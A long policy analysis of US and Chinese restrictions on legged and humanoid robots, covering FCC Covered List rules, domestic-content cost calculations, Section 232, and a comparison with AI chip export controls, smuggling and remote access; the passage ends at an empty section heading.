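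The licence is free, but a company has to test its robots against the thresholds, investigate its customers and keep stock while it waits for the licence. Unitree can hire people to do that. A start-up that has just found its first dealer in Turkey may struggle, and the dealer may not want to reveal its customers to a supplier that could then approach them directly.

Lost sales of legged robots would cost the Chinese state a negligible amount. China exported $1.74 billion of robots of all kinds in 2025, according to the commerce ministry's export guide, *出口商品技术指南——机器人* (2026), which is about 0.05 percent of its total exports. Any sales Chinese companies lose would probably go to Boston Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics, whose robots don't need a Chinese licence.

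## US import restrictions and the cost of building without Chinese parts

On 28 July 2026, four months before China announced its licences for legged robots, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, including the humanoids that China's rule doesn't restrict. Equipment on the list can't receive a new FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. The listing therefore closed the US market to new models of these robots.

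The law requires the FCC to list equipment once national security agencies find that it poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC gives the agencies' two reasons in its notice (FCC, 2026): dependence on foreign robots leaves the supply open to disruption, and outsiders could spy through connected robots or take control of them.

The rule names no country, and its wording applies equally to a Swiss robot dog or a humanoid that an American company builds in Mexico. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as widely understood to target China, and Constantin's *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (2026) calls China the real target.

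### Which robots the list covers

According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a robot must move on the ground, work at a distance from the person in charge, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station, to be covered. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. The software may run on a remote server, so a maker can't avoid the rule by moving the AI model to the cloud.

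Humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many warehouse carriers meet this definition, and most robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners probably do too. It excludes fixed factory arms, which do far more paid work than humanoids. It also excludes connected cars, trains, underwater vehicles and many medical devices.

The robot entry on the FCC's Covered List bars no parts, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), whereas the drone entry, added in December 2025, also bars eight categories of drone parts. An American company can still import Chinese actuators and build a robot around them, but its ability to sell the robot depends on how much of the total component cost is American.

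The FCC revised its rules on 20 August, mostly for power inverters, which it had listed on the same day as robots. The definition of a robot did not change, but Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports new guidance that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along set routes, may also be covered. Warehouses use many more of these vehicles than humanoids, so the guidance may affect more American businesses today than the ban on humanoids.

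### Models already on sale

Companies can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July. A robot that was already in an American warehouse on that date but had no authorisation doesn't qualify. An FCC fact sheet says owners can keep using their robots and the listing doesn't affect federal agencies' purchases. Companies can still import small batches of prototypes for development or testing, according to Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*.

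The approved models will slowly go out of date because any new model or variant needs its own authorisation. If Unitree keeps releasing humanoids at its past rate of four in just over two years, American buyers could be about four models behind by the end of 2028.

The FCC's ordinary rules would also have stopped makers from modifying approved robots, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived that restriction for software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so if a supplier stops making a camera or a circuit board, the robot's maker may have no legal way to fit a different one and keep selling the robot in the United States.

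In October the FCC allowed a company to change the hardware of an approved robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The company was apparently Intel, since TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver that month for its foreign-made factory robots. The decision suggests that a company may get relief if it can show why it needs a particular machine, though Intel has better lawyers and more political connections than most robot buyers.

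### Conditional Approval

The Intel waiver concerned a robot that the FCC had already authorised. To sell a new foreign-produced model, a maker needs a Conditional Approval from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The department can approve one robot or a whole class, such as all of one company's robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

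Makers have to apply by 1 January 2028, and the application is demanding. Morgan Lewis lists its main contents:

- everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company, and any foreign government influence over it
- a full bill of materials, with the country of origin of each component
- parts that have only one supplier, and what the company would do if that supplier failed
- a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with the planned investment, hiring and factory space

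The company must then report on its progress every quarter. The department has no deadline for deciding, and its decisions are final. The FCC has said that a drone approval ends if the maker doesn't follow its plan. Robot makers that break the terms of their approval also lose it, and they can't apply again.

Conditional Approval lets a foreign maker keep selling in the United States while it moves production there, but a Japanese company that wants to build its robots in Japan indefinitely has little to offer in exchange for approval. Conditional Approval may suit a large group such as Hyundai, which already planned to build an American factory.

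Like China's export licences, the applications will also give officials a lot of information about the industry. US officials will learn which of the applicants' parts have a single supplier, and which country that supplier is in.

### When a robot counts as American

The Covered List takes its definition of "foreign-produced" from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot is foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product", which means that it is manufactured in the United States and that domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for products delivered from 2029. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese company's robot could pass if it were built in an American factory with enough American parts, and Tesla's Optimus would fail if it were assembled in Shanghai.

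A hypothetical humanoid robot is assembled in Texas from Chinese actuators, which make up half of its component cost, and American parts.

domestic share = 50% + (50% × share of actuator spending that goes to US parts)

| Actuator spending on US parts | Domestic share of component cost | Delivered through 2028 | Delivered from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Fails | Fails |
| 30% | 65% | Fails, just | Fails |
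| 31% | 65.5% | Passes | Fails |
| 50% | 75% | Passes | Fails, just |
| 51% | 75.5% | Passes | Passes |

The company must move more than 30 percent of its actuator spending to American suppliers, and more than half from 2029. Switching to Japanese actuators would not meet this requirement. The Pentagon's purchasing rules count parts from certain allied countries as domestic, but Sidley notes that the Covered List uses the general federal rule, which counts them as foreign.

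Few humanoids will use only American parts apart from their actuators. Bank of America Institute projects that in 2030 computing and batteries will make up 14 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and actuators and hands 70 percent. If the computing and batteries are foreign, the maker can spend only another 21 percent of the total on foreign parts under the 65 percent domestic-content test. At least 70 percent of the spending on actuators and hands would then have to be American, even if all the remaining parts were American. Under the 75 percent test, that share would rise to about 84 percent.

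Morgan Lewis points to an exception that could undo much of this. The purchasing rules generally waive the component-cost test for commercial off-the-shelf goods and require only that the goods be made in the United States. If the same waiver applies to the Covered List, a humanoid assembled in Texas could stay off the list even with Chinese actuators in every joint. But off-the-shelf goods must already have sold in substantial quantities, which a new robot awaiting authorisation can hardly have done in the United States. A company relying on the exception would also be taking a serious legal risk, because it has to certify to the FCC that its robot isn't covered.

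### Chinese parts inside American parts

The Buy American test covers only the components that go directly into the finished product. If a factory in Ohio manufactures an actuator for a robot, the actuator's full cost counts as domestic, even if the reducer, bearings and magnets inside it came from China. The factory has to do enough work for the actuator to count as manufactured there, and how much is enough is open to dispute.

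This limits what the rule can do about China's leverage. Even at a high price, the magnets in a humanoid cost about $350, less than 1 percent of a $44,000 bill of materials. A robot could be 99 percent American by cost, and its production line would still stop if Beijing refused a magnet licence. To reduce that risk, a rule would have to take into account how long each part would take to replace. The Conditional Approval form comes closer because it includes a question about single suppliers, but a company whose robot passes the cost test doesn't have to fill it in.

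### What it costs to do without China

Morgan Stanley estimates that the actuators for one humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere. It also estimates that the parts for a whole robot, modelled on the second generation of Tesla's Optimus, cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Other publications usually repeat these figures without the assumptions behind them, which makes the figures hard to check.

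Actuators cost about 2.6 times as much to build without Chinese parts, and SemiAnalysis estimates that robot arms also cost more. But both comparisons come from a young industry, where a non-Chinese supplier may be making a few hundred units by hand, so the price gaps could change quickly as orders grow.

The non-Chinese estimate presumably includes Japanese and German parts, which the FCC's test counts as foreign, so it doesn't measure the cost of building with American parts. American actuators might cost even more, because few companies make them in volume.

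Suppose, though, that a full set of American actuators costs $58,000. The Texan humanoid has 30 equally priced actuators, which cost $22,000 in total from China. Its other parts are all American and cost another $22,000. Each Chinese actuator that the company replaces with an American one adds $1,200 to the cost of the robot.

| | All-Chinese actuators | Enough US actuators for 65% | Enough for 75% | All-US actuators |
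|---|---|---|---|---|
| US actuators | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Total cost of parts | $44,000 | $51,200 | $57,200 | $80,000 |
| Domestic share | 50% | 65.6% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Increase in cost | – | 16% | 30% | 82% |

Because the test measures cost, an expensive American part counts for more than a cheap one. The company therefore needs to replace fewer actuators than it would if American and Chinese ones cost the same. At equal prices, it would need to replace ten to meet the lower threshold and 16 to meet the higher. A maker could even improve its score by overpaying an American supplier. If the company switched to Japanese actuators at $58,000 instead, its domestic share would fall from 50 percent to 27.5 percent, although it would no longer depend on China for complete actuators.

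The increases of 16 and 30 percent are probably too low. They rest on the assumption that the other parts are already American and cost the same as Chinese ones, but Morgan Stanley's totals imply that those parts also cost about three times as much outside China. Still, passing the FCC's test costs much less than removing every Chinese part, and people on both sides of the argument tend to treat the two costs as the same.

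*8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) reports research by the robot software company OpenMind suggesting that the ban could triple prices, from $50,000 to $150,000. That is close to Morgan Stanley's ratio for a robot with no Chinese parts, though the rule doesn't require removing them all. OpenMind also has an interest in cheap robots, since it sells software that runs on other companies' machines.

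For some buyers, however, the cost increase could be more than threefold. A laboratory planning to buy the successor to Unitree's cheap R1 won't find an American humanoid at a similar price.

### Unitree as a Chinese military company

The FCC's test depends on where a robot and its parts come from. In June 2026 the Department of War also acted against Unitree by name, adding it to the department's list of Chinese military companies. The list covers firms that the department believes work with China's armed forces or support its defence industry.

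Under a law that Congress passed in 2023, the Defense Department can't sign contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it can't buy their goods through other sellers. The law exempts components, so an American company could in principle sell the army a robot with a Unitree motor in it, though few would want to justify that choice to military officials.

The two measures cover different buyers. The FCC's listing doesn't affect federal purchases, while the military list does little to stop a university or a warehouse from buying a G1 that already has FCC authorisation. Robots that Unitree built in Ohio from American parts could pass the FCC's test, but the Pentagon still couldn't buy them. The military list may also deter private customers, especially those with defence contracts.

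### Robot arms and the Section 232 investigation

The FCC's listing does not cover fixed factory arms, but a separate Commerce Department investigation does. The department opened that investigation into robots, industrial machinery and their parts on 2 September 2025, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The National Association of Manufacturers estimated in *New Section 232 Investigation Could Stall Investments in U.S* that the investigation could affect about half a trillion dollars of equipment and inputs, more than any earlier Section 232 investigation.

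Trump signed the resulting proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026), on 28 October. It found that the imports threaten to impair national security, partly because American companies don't make enough of these machines to meet the country's defence needs, but it imposed no tariffs. According to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026), the commerce secretary and the trade representative must negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose and update the president within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. If the talks fail, Trump may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to attract investment in American production.

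According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), this was the third time in about three months that the administration had chosen talks over tariffs after such an investigation; the first two investigations covered wind turbines and commercial aircraft. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis told the trade press that the decision showed where policy was heading and shouldn't be read as a tariff on robots today.

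The restraint makes sense because most industrial robots in the United States come from Japan and Germany. A tariff on these robots would make American factories more expensive to automate, including those meant to make replacements for Chinese robot parts.

The same is true of machine tools. Sun (2026) calculates in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025, and that domestic output would have to grow by 63 to 83 percent to replace those imports. Sun found no confirmed American volume builder of precision grinders or of the grinding machines for small gears. A company that wants to make reducers in the United States will probably have to buy some of its equipment from Japan, Switzerland or Germany. Imports of grinding machines are already rising, by 29.5 percent on Sun's figures.

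Tariffs on parts could also make the FCC's test harder to pass, because the purchasing rules include import duty in the cost of a foreign component. A 25 percent tariff would raise the counted cost of the Texan humanoid's Chinese actuators from $22,000 to $27,500 and lower the robot's domestic share from 50 to 44 percent.

### New plants in the United States and allied countries

Most of the new American capacity is for assembling robots. Figure AI's first line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year at full capacity. Agility Robotics designed its factory in Oregon for up to 10,000. Hyundai, the South Korean owner of Boston Dynamics, announced plans in 2025 for an American factory that could build 30,000 robots a year.

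If all of these were humanoids with 30 actuators each, the three factories would need about 1.6 million actuators a year. American plants would have to supply more than 300,000 of them at the earlier example's minimum of six per robot, and over 570,000 at the 75 percent threshold. Figure AI and Tesla may make many of their own actuators, but smaller companies will need suppliers.

Industrial robot makers are moving some production too. 商傳媒 lists Fanuc, Yaskawa and the American group Teradyne Robotics among companies that have announced investments in the United States. Teradyne has built its mobile robots in Denmark. If they meet the definition in the FCC's rule, the company's planned Michigan plant could also help it keep selling new models to American warehouses. Yaskawa announced a $180 million campus in Wisconsin in 2025, before the FCC acted. Its arms are exempt from the Covered List,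 so fear of tariffs and a wish to be near customers better explain that investment.

Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the components company Novanta, sees sensors, actuators and precision gears as the gaps where American manufacturers need the most help, according to 商傳媒's summary of his remarks. Magnet plants are further along, though most of their output already has customers.

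Japan, South Korea and Europe have more of the missing skills. A complete actuator from Harmonic Drive Systems could count as domestic if it came from the company's American factory, but not if it came from Japan. South Korea's government launched an alliance of humanoid companies and universities in 2025, with plans for more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) of investment by 2030. Schaeffler has agreed to supply actuators to two European humanoid makers, Neura Robotics of Germany and Humanoid of Britain.

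These are mostly plans and contracts, and none of them shows that a non-Chinese factory can make hundreds of thousands of humanoid actuators at a competitive price. Even the Chinese suppliers are waiting for orders, as Leaderdrive's postponed plant shows.

The FCC's test may also work against plants in allied countries. An American assembler can spend up to 35 percent of its component budget abroad, and Chinese and Japanese parts both count toward that limit. An assembler that wants to save money will use its foreign share on Chinese parts. If the FCC had counted allied parts as domestic, the assembler could have reached the threshold with Japanese reducers and Korean actuators that companies already know how to make.

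### Would protection build a supply base?

The ban's supporters usually cite spying first. Gavin Kenneally, the chief executive of Ghost Robotics, told Koetsier that "Spyware on Chinese robots inside the US is an active fact." His company competes with Unitree in selling robot dogs, but the data that Unitree's G1 sent to China give his claim some support. Barring new Chinese models limits how many such machines enter American buildings, but it doesn't affect the ones already there. Companies can also keep importing the authorised models, whose flaws will remain unless their makers fix them.

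The listing also covers robots from countries not accused of spying. Samuel Reeves, who runs the robot safety company FORT Robotics, argues that it is too broad and needlessly hurts allies. He seems right about cybersecurity, because a Swiss robot dog with secure software is no riskier than an American one. The broad rule is easier to defend on supply grounds, because it at least gives every foreign maker a reason to invest in the United States.

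According to Koetsier, the research firm IDC forecasts that the ban could reduce the number of humanoids in the American market by 41 percent by 2027 and 58 percent by 2030, and cost more than $6 billion in revenue. These figures depend on IDC's estimate of how the market would have grown without the ban, which is uncertain because it is not yet clear how many robots factories want. Some reduction is plausible because the ban removes the cheapest new models first, and most current buyers are laboratories with fixed budgets.

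The ban could slow American deployment of humanoids and still increase sales for American parts makers. Suppose that Americans would have bought 100 humanoids in 2030 without the ban and buy 42 with it. If all 42 just meet the 75 percent test, and spending on parts per robot stays the same, American suppliers sell 31.5 robots' worth of parts (42 × 0.75). Their sales rise if they would otherwise have supplied less than 31.5 percent of the parts for the 100 robots. They probably would have supplied less, because cheap Chinese humanoids would have been on sale.

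Those suppliers would still need to become much cheaper. At the 20 percent learning rate used earlier, the cost of a set of actuators falls from $58,000 to $22,000 after cumulative output grows about twentyfold (4.3 doublings). A supplier that had made 100,000 actuators would have to reach two million, enough for about 67,000 humanoids. Chinese costs would also have fallen by then, and part of the gap comes from wages and nearby suppliers, so production experience alone wouldn't close it.

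Brad Porter, chief executive of the robot maker Cobot, calls the ban a "sensible first step" but warns that "protection and leadership are different things." A protected company can raise its prices instead of improving its actuators, which is more likely if the ban looks permanent and only a few companies can pass the test. The ban has no fixed end date, so these companies are under less pressure to improve. The January 2028 deadline applies only to applications for Conditional Approval, so new foreign competitors will find it even harder to enter after that date.

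Once American companies stop buying new Chinese humanoids, Beijing gains nothing by threatening to withhold them. But the United States will have a larger assembly industry that needs Chinese magnets, and probably Chinese reducers and bearings. Until other suppliers can provide those parts, a Chinese embargo on them would do more damage than before the ban.

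## How robot hardware compares with advanced chips as a chokepoint

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a Chinese embargo on magnets or reducers would be a similar policy. The chip controls provide four years of evidence on what happens when one country withholds hardware that another needs for AI. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that others must pass through and that few actors control, and advanced chips fit that description better than almost any robot part. Even so, some restricted chips have reached China, and Chinese companies now make many more chips of their own.

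### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the chips in dozens of layers on silicon discs. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the disc. Finer patterns let TSMC fit more transistors on a chip.

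TSMC makes the finest layers of its chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the previous generation of machines. A laser produces the light by hitting some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Glass and air absorb it, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

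A factory without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography can still make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make the processor for a 2023 Huawei phone. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each exposure spoils 1 percent of the chips. With one exposure per layer, 82 percent of the chips survive (0.99²⁰), but with four, only 45 percent do (0.99⁸⁰).

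An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Ordinary memory would deliver data too slowly, leaving the processor idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, though China's CXMT has been developing its own. Finally, most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its programs.

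The United States controls only part of the chip supply chain. It claims the right to block foreign-made chips produced with American technology, but only the Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, as it has done for EUV machines bound for China since 2019. China can withhold magnets without the help of other governments. Its suspended rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths seems to borrow from the American claim over foreign-made chips.

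### Why compute looks governable

Compute means the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full account of why governments can control it more easily than data, algorithms or talent. They identify four properties:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. It needs a large building and a big grid connection.
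- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two users can't run it at full capacity at the same time. A published algorithm, by contrast, costs nothing to copy.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.
- **Concentration.** In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres.

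Robots are about as excludable as chips. Two warehouses can't use the same humanoid at once, and nobody can download a copy. Robots are harder to measure than chips because they vary more in size and ability. They are also harder to detect, since a workshop that assembles 100 humanoids a month looks like any other small factory.

Sastry and colleagues wrote about how governments could oversee AI, including within their own borders. They note that chip supply is slow to expand, but their list doesn't include what a country loses by imposing an embargo, which matters a great deal in a dispute between countries. They also limit their argument to data centres. They don't expect any single actor to control most of the smaller chips that run AI models in phones and other devices, and a robot's onboard computer belongs in that group.

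### Chips and robot parts under the four conditions

The table applies the conditions for leverage set out at the start of the report. It separates magnets from other robot parts because the evidence for the two differs so much.

| Condition | Advanced AI chips | Rare-earth magnets | Other robot parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable suppliers | One for EUV machines, one for most of the best chips, three for most high-bandwidth memory | China makes about 94% of sintered magnets and separates nearly all dysprosium and terbium | Several firms in Japan, China and Europe for reducers and screws; Korean and Japanese firms for batteries |
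| Time to replace | EUV took decades to develop; China has a prototype but was not expected to make chips with it before 2028 | About three years for a large new magnet plant | Probably 5–10 months for Skydio's batteries; mostly testing time for ordinary strain-wave reducers |
| Detecting diversion | Easy for a large cluster, hard for small shipments; Nvidia now accepts that smuggling occurs | Licences name the buyer, but magnets can leave China inside finished motors | Hard; Ukrainian firms kept buying Chinese drone motors through middlemen |
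| Sender's loss | Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025 | Magnet exports to the United States are worth about $320 million a year | Small at first, but customers may not return |

The replacement times differ mainly because the technologies differ in age. Walton Musser invented the strain-wave gear in the 1950s, and neodymium magnets date from the early 1980s. Many companies have had time to learn how to make both, even if few make them cheaply. EUV machines entered mass production only in about 2019, after decades of work and billions of dollars. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

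A robot has many more kinds of parts than an AI chip has critical suppliers. This makes an embargo easier to withstand, because most of the parts have several makers and engineers can redesign around some of them. But it also gives the country imposing the embargo more chances to control a part that the target can't replace, and it needs only one. For China that part is the magnet. China's position in magnets comes more from its refineries and decades of low prices than from a machine that nobody else can build.

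Robot parts are easier to divert than advanced chips. That 20,000-chip cluster fills 2,500 servers, which weigh about 325 tonnes and cost around $800 million. A smuggler would have to move all of them and find a building with enough power. The magnets for 1,000 humanoids weigh 3.5 tonnes and cost about $180,000 at China's average export price. They would fit in a small lorry, and after assembly nobody could tell where they came from without taking a motor apart. But a smuggler could supply a start-up more easily than Tesla, which would struggle to hide the origin of thousands of tonnes of magnets from its own auditors.

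The $320 million in the table is the value of the roughly 6,100 tonnes of magnets that the United States imports from China each year, at about $52 a kilogram. Nvidia's sales in China were more than 50 times as large. But this comparison overstates what the United States gives up by restricting chip sales, because AI chips have been so scarce that Nvidia could often sell the capacity it had reserved for Chinese customers to someone else. A magnet exporter may not have another buyer for what it would have sold to the United States.

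### How well the chip controls have worked

As of December 2026, the best Chinese AI models still trail the best American ones by months rather than years. That gap is a poor measure of how well the export controls on chips work, because it also reflects differences in talent, money and research, and because Chinese developers have used American chips throughout. There is some direct evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

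The chip shortage may also limit how much AI China can use. Sastry and colleagues point out that companies spend most of their compute on running models for customers. A country with a nearly equal model but a third as many chips can serve far fewer people or run far fewer AI agents.

Chinese chip output has grown quickly. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC of AI chips shipped to data centres in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000, and Huawei's growth made up for at most about half of that drop.

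The other large Chinese suppliers were Alibaba's T-Head with 7 percent of shipments, Cambricon with 5, Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Together with Huawei they had 47 percent, and IDC tracks six more Chinese companies. Both claims in the title of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, are therefore plausible, because shipment counts don't measure how much work each chip can do, and developers training the most advanced models still prefer Nvidia's.

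It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. But a Chinese data-centre owner who can't be sure of next year's Nvidia delivery has a strong reason to try Huawei's chips, just as a Chinese robot maker would try Leaderdrive's reducers if Japan stopped selling. The United States has added to the uncertainty by reversing its policy. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and it allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Many of the chips in IDC's count may therefore have been legal sales.

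### Smuggling and rented chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

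Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang heard of the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips. Nobody has established how many reached China.

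The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the United States can't track expensive chips that come from a single company, China would find it much harder to track $12 drone motors from hundreds of workshops.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. A developer in Hangzhou can rent servers in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and get back a trained model. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, referred to reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

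The US Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets this gap. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop.

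Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the American government considers diversion more likely there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies with American headquarters can avoid this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Johnson reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licences. It is therefore too early to judge the results. The rule will probably affect new chips more than installed ones, since the licences apply to exports and transfers.

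Renting chips in another country can get around a chip embargo, but renting robots abroad wouldn't replace robots in American workplaces, because a warehouse in Ohio can't use a humanoid in Shenzhen to move its boxes. An American laboratory could still pay for time on robots in another country to record training data, so a robot embargo would limit its research less than it would limit the use of robots in American workplaces.

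### Nvidia inside Chinese robots

Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia too. Its Jetson modules are hand-sized computers that run AI models inside a robot, so it can move its arm without waiting for a distant server. MERICS reports that UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor, and that most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products in some way.

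AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech made about 80 percent of the humanoids shipped in 2025, but the share containing an Nvidia Jetson computer may be far lower. Unitree puts one in developer versions of its G1 but not in the basic model. The share is unknown because the available lists show which companies are Nvidia customers, not how many of their robots contain a Jetson.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia's software to train robots. In a simulator, thousands of virtual humanoids can practise walking at once, which is faster than trial and error on a real robot and avoids damaging it. Unitree trains its robots in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, and Galbot used Isaac Sim to generate a set of simulated hand grasps. In January 2025 Huang presented 14 robotics companies that used Cosmos, Nvidia's platform for generating virtual training scenes. Six were Chinese, according to Cheung, including AgiBot, Fourier, Unitree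 and the carmaker XPeng. Alibaba's cloud business uses GR00T, Nvidia's AI model for humanoids.

The US government would struggle to take back the software. Nvidia has released GR00T and Cosmos for anyone to download, so an embargo could stop only new versions and support. Engineers can also use other simulators, such as Google DeepMind's free MuJoCo. But Cheung reports that Nvidia used its simulation tools to update GR00T in 36 hours, when collecting the data by hand would have taken months. Losing access to such tools could therefore slow a developer considerably.

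Chinese companies make some replacements for the onboard computer. In November 2025, XPeng presented a humanoid that runs on three chips it had designed for cars. D-Robotics, a spin-off from the Chinese car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, sells computers for smaller robots. These products mainly lack Nvidia's software and the large number of engineers who know it.

A chip designed in China may also need a foreign factory, and Horizon has used TSMC to make its car chips. The American rule of November 2026 gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their advanced chips aren't controlled. Many robot chips may still qualify as uncontrolled, since they are usually much less powerful than data-centre chips, but Washington could hinder Jetson's competitors by limiting their access to foreign factories.

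American controls mostly don't cover Jetson chips. MERICS explains that the chips have relatively little memory bandwidth and can't connect to one another, which makes them unsuitable for training large models. It adds that this could change as the chips become more powerful.

If the United States banned sales of Nvidia's Jetson modules to Chinese companies, the ban would hurt those companies more than Nvidia. They build 1,500 humanoids a month that need a Jetson, and they have three months of modules in stock. Moving their software to a Chinese chip takes nine months, so they would lose six months of production, or 9,000 robots. At $3,000 a module, Nvidia would lose $4.5 million a month, a negligible share of its revenue.

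The Chinese companies could guard against the ban by buying another six months' supply of modules for $27 million. They could also buy modules later through dealers, since universities and hobbyists worldwide order Jetsons and a few thousand fit in a van. Onboard computers therefore give the United States some leverage over Chinese robot makers, but only if it acts before they stock up, and probably for less than a year.

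### Robot hardware as China's answer to chip controls

The Body Problem describes a conventional view in Washington that the United States depends on foreign suppliers for robot parts the way it depends on Taiwan for chips. If that were true, China could respond to American chip controls by withholding the machines that American AI needs to act in the physical world.

The best evidence for this view is the magnet dispute of 2025, when China obtained concessions, including the return of chip-design software, within about two months. Robots also have physical advantages as a chokepoint, because no one can copy them or use a robot located elsewhere to do local work. As AI models become cheaper and more widely available, more of their value could come from machines that weld, carry and build, and a country short of those machines would fall behind however good its models were.

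China's counterpart to American chip control is its refining and magnet industry. Cutting off those supplies can hurt robot makers, along with many other manufacturers. The dispute showed how much leverage magnets give China, though it hurt carmakers most. For reducers, batteries and finished robot arms, American buyers have suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Europe. The Body Problem cites trade data showing that Japan, Germany and South Korea supplied almost 65 percent of American robotics imports, while China supplied 4.2 percent.

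A chip embargo would also affect more activity than an embargo on humanoids. A shortage of chips limits every use of AI, including training models for robots, while a shortage of humanoids today mostly limits research. That difference would shrink if robots came to do much of the world's physical work.

### Mutual dependence as a deterrent

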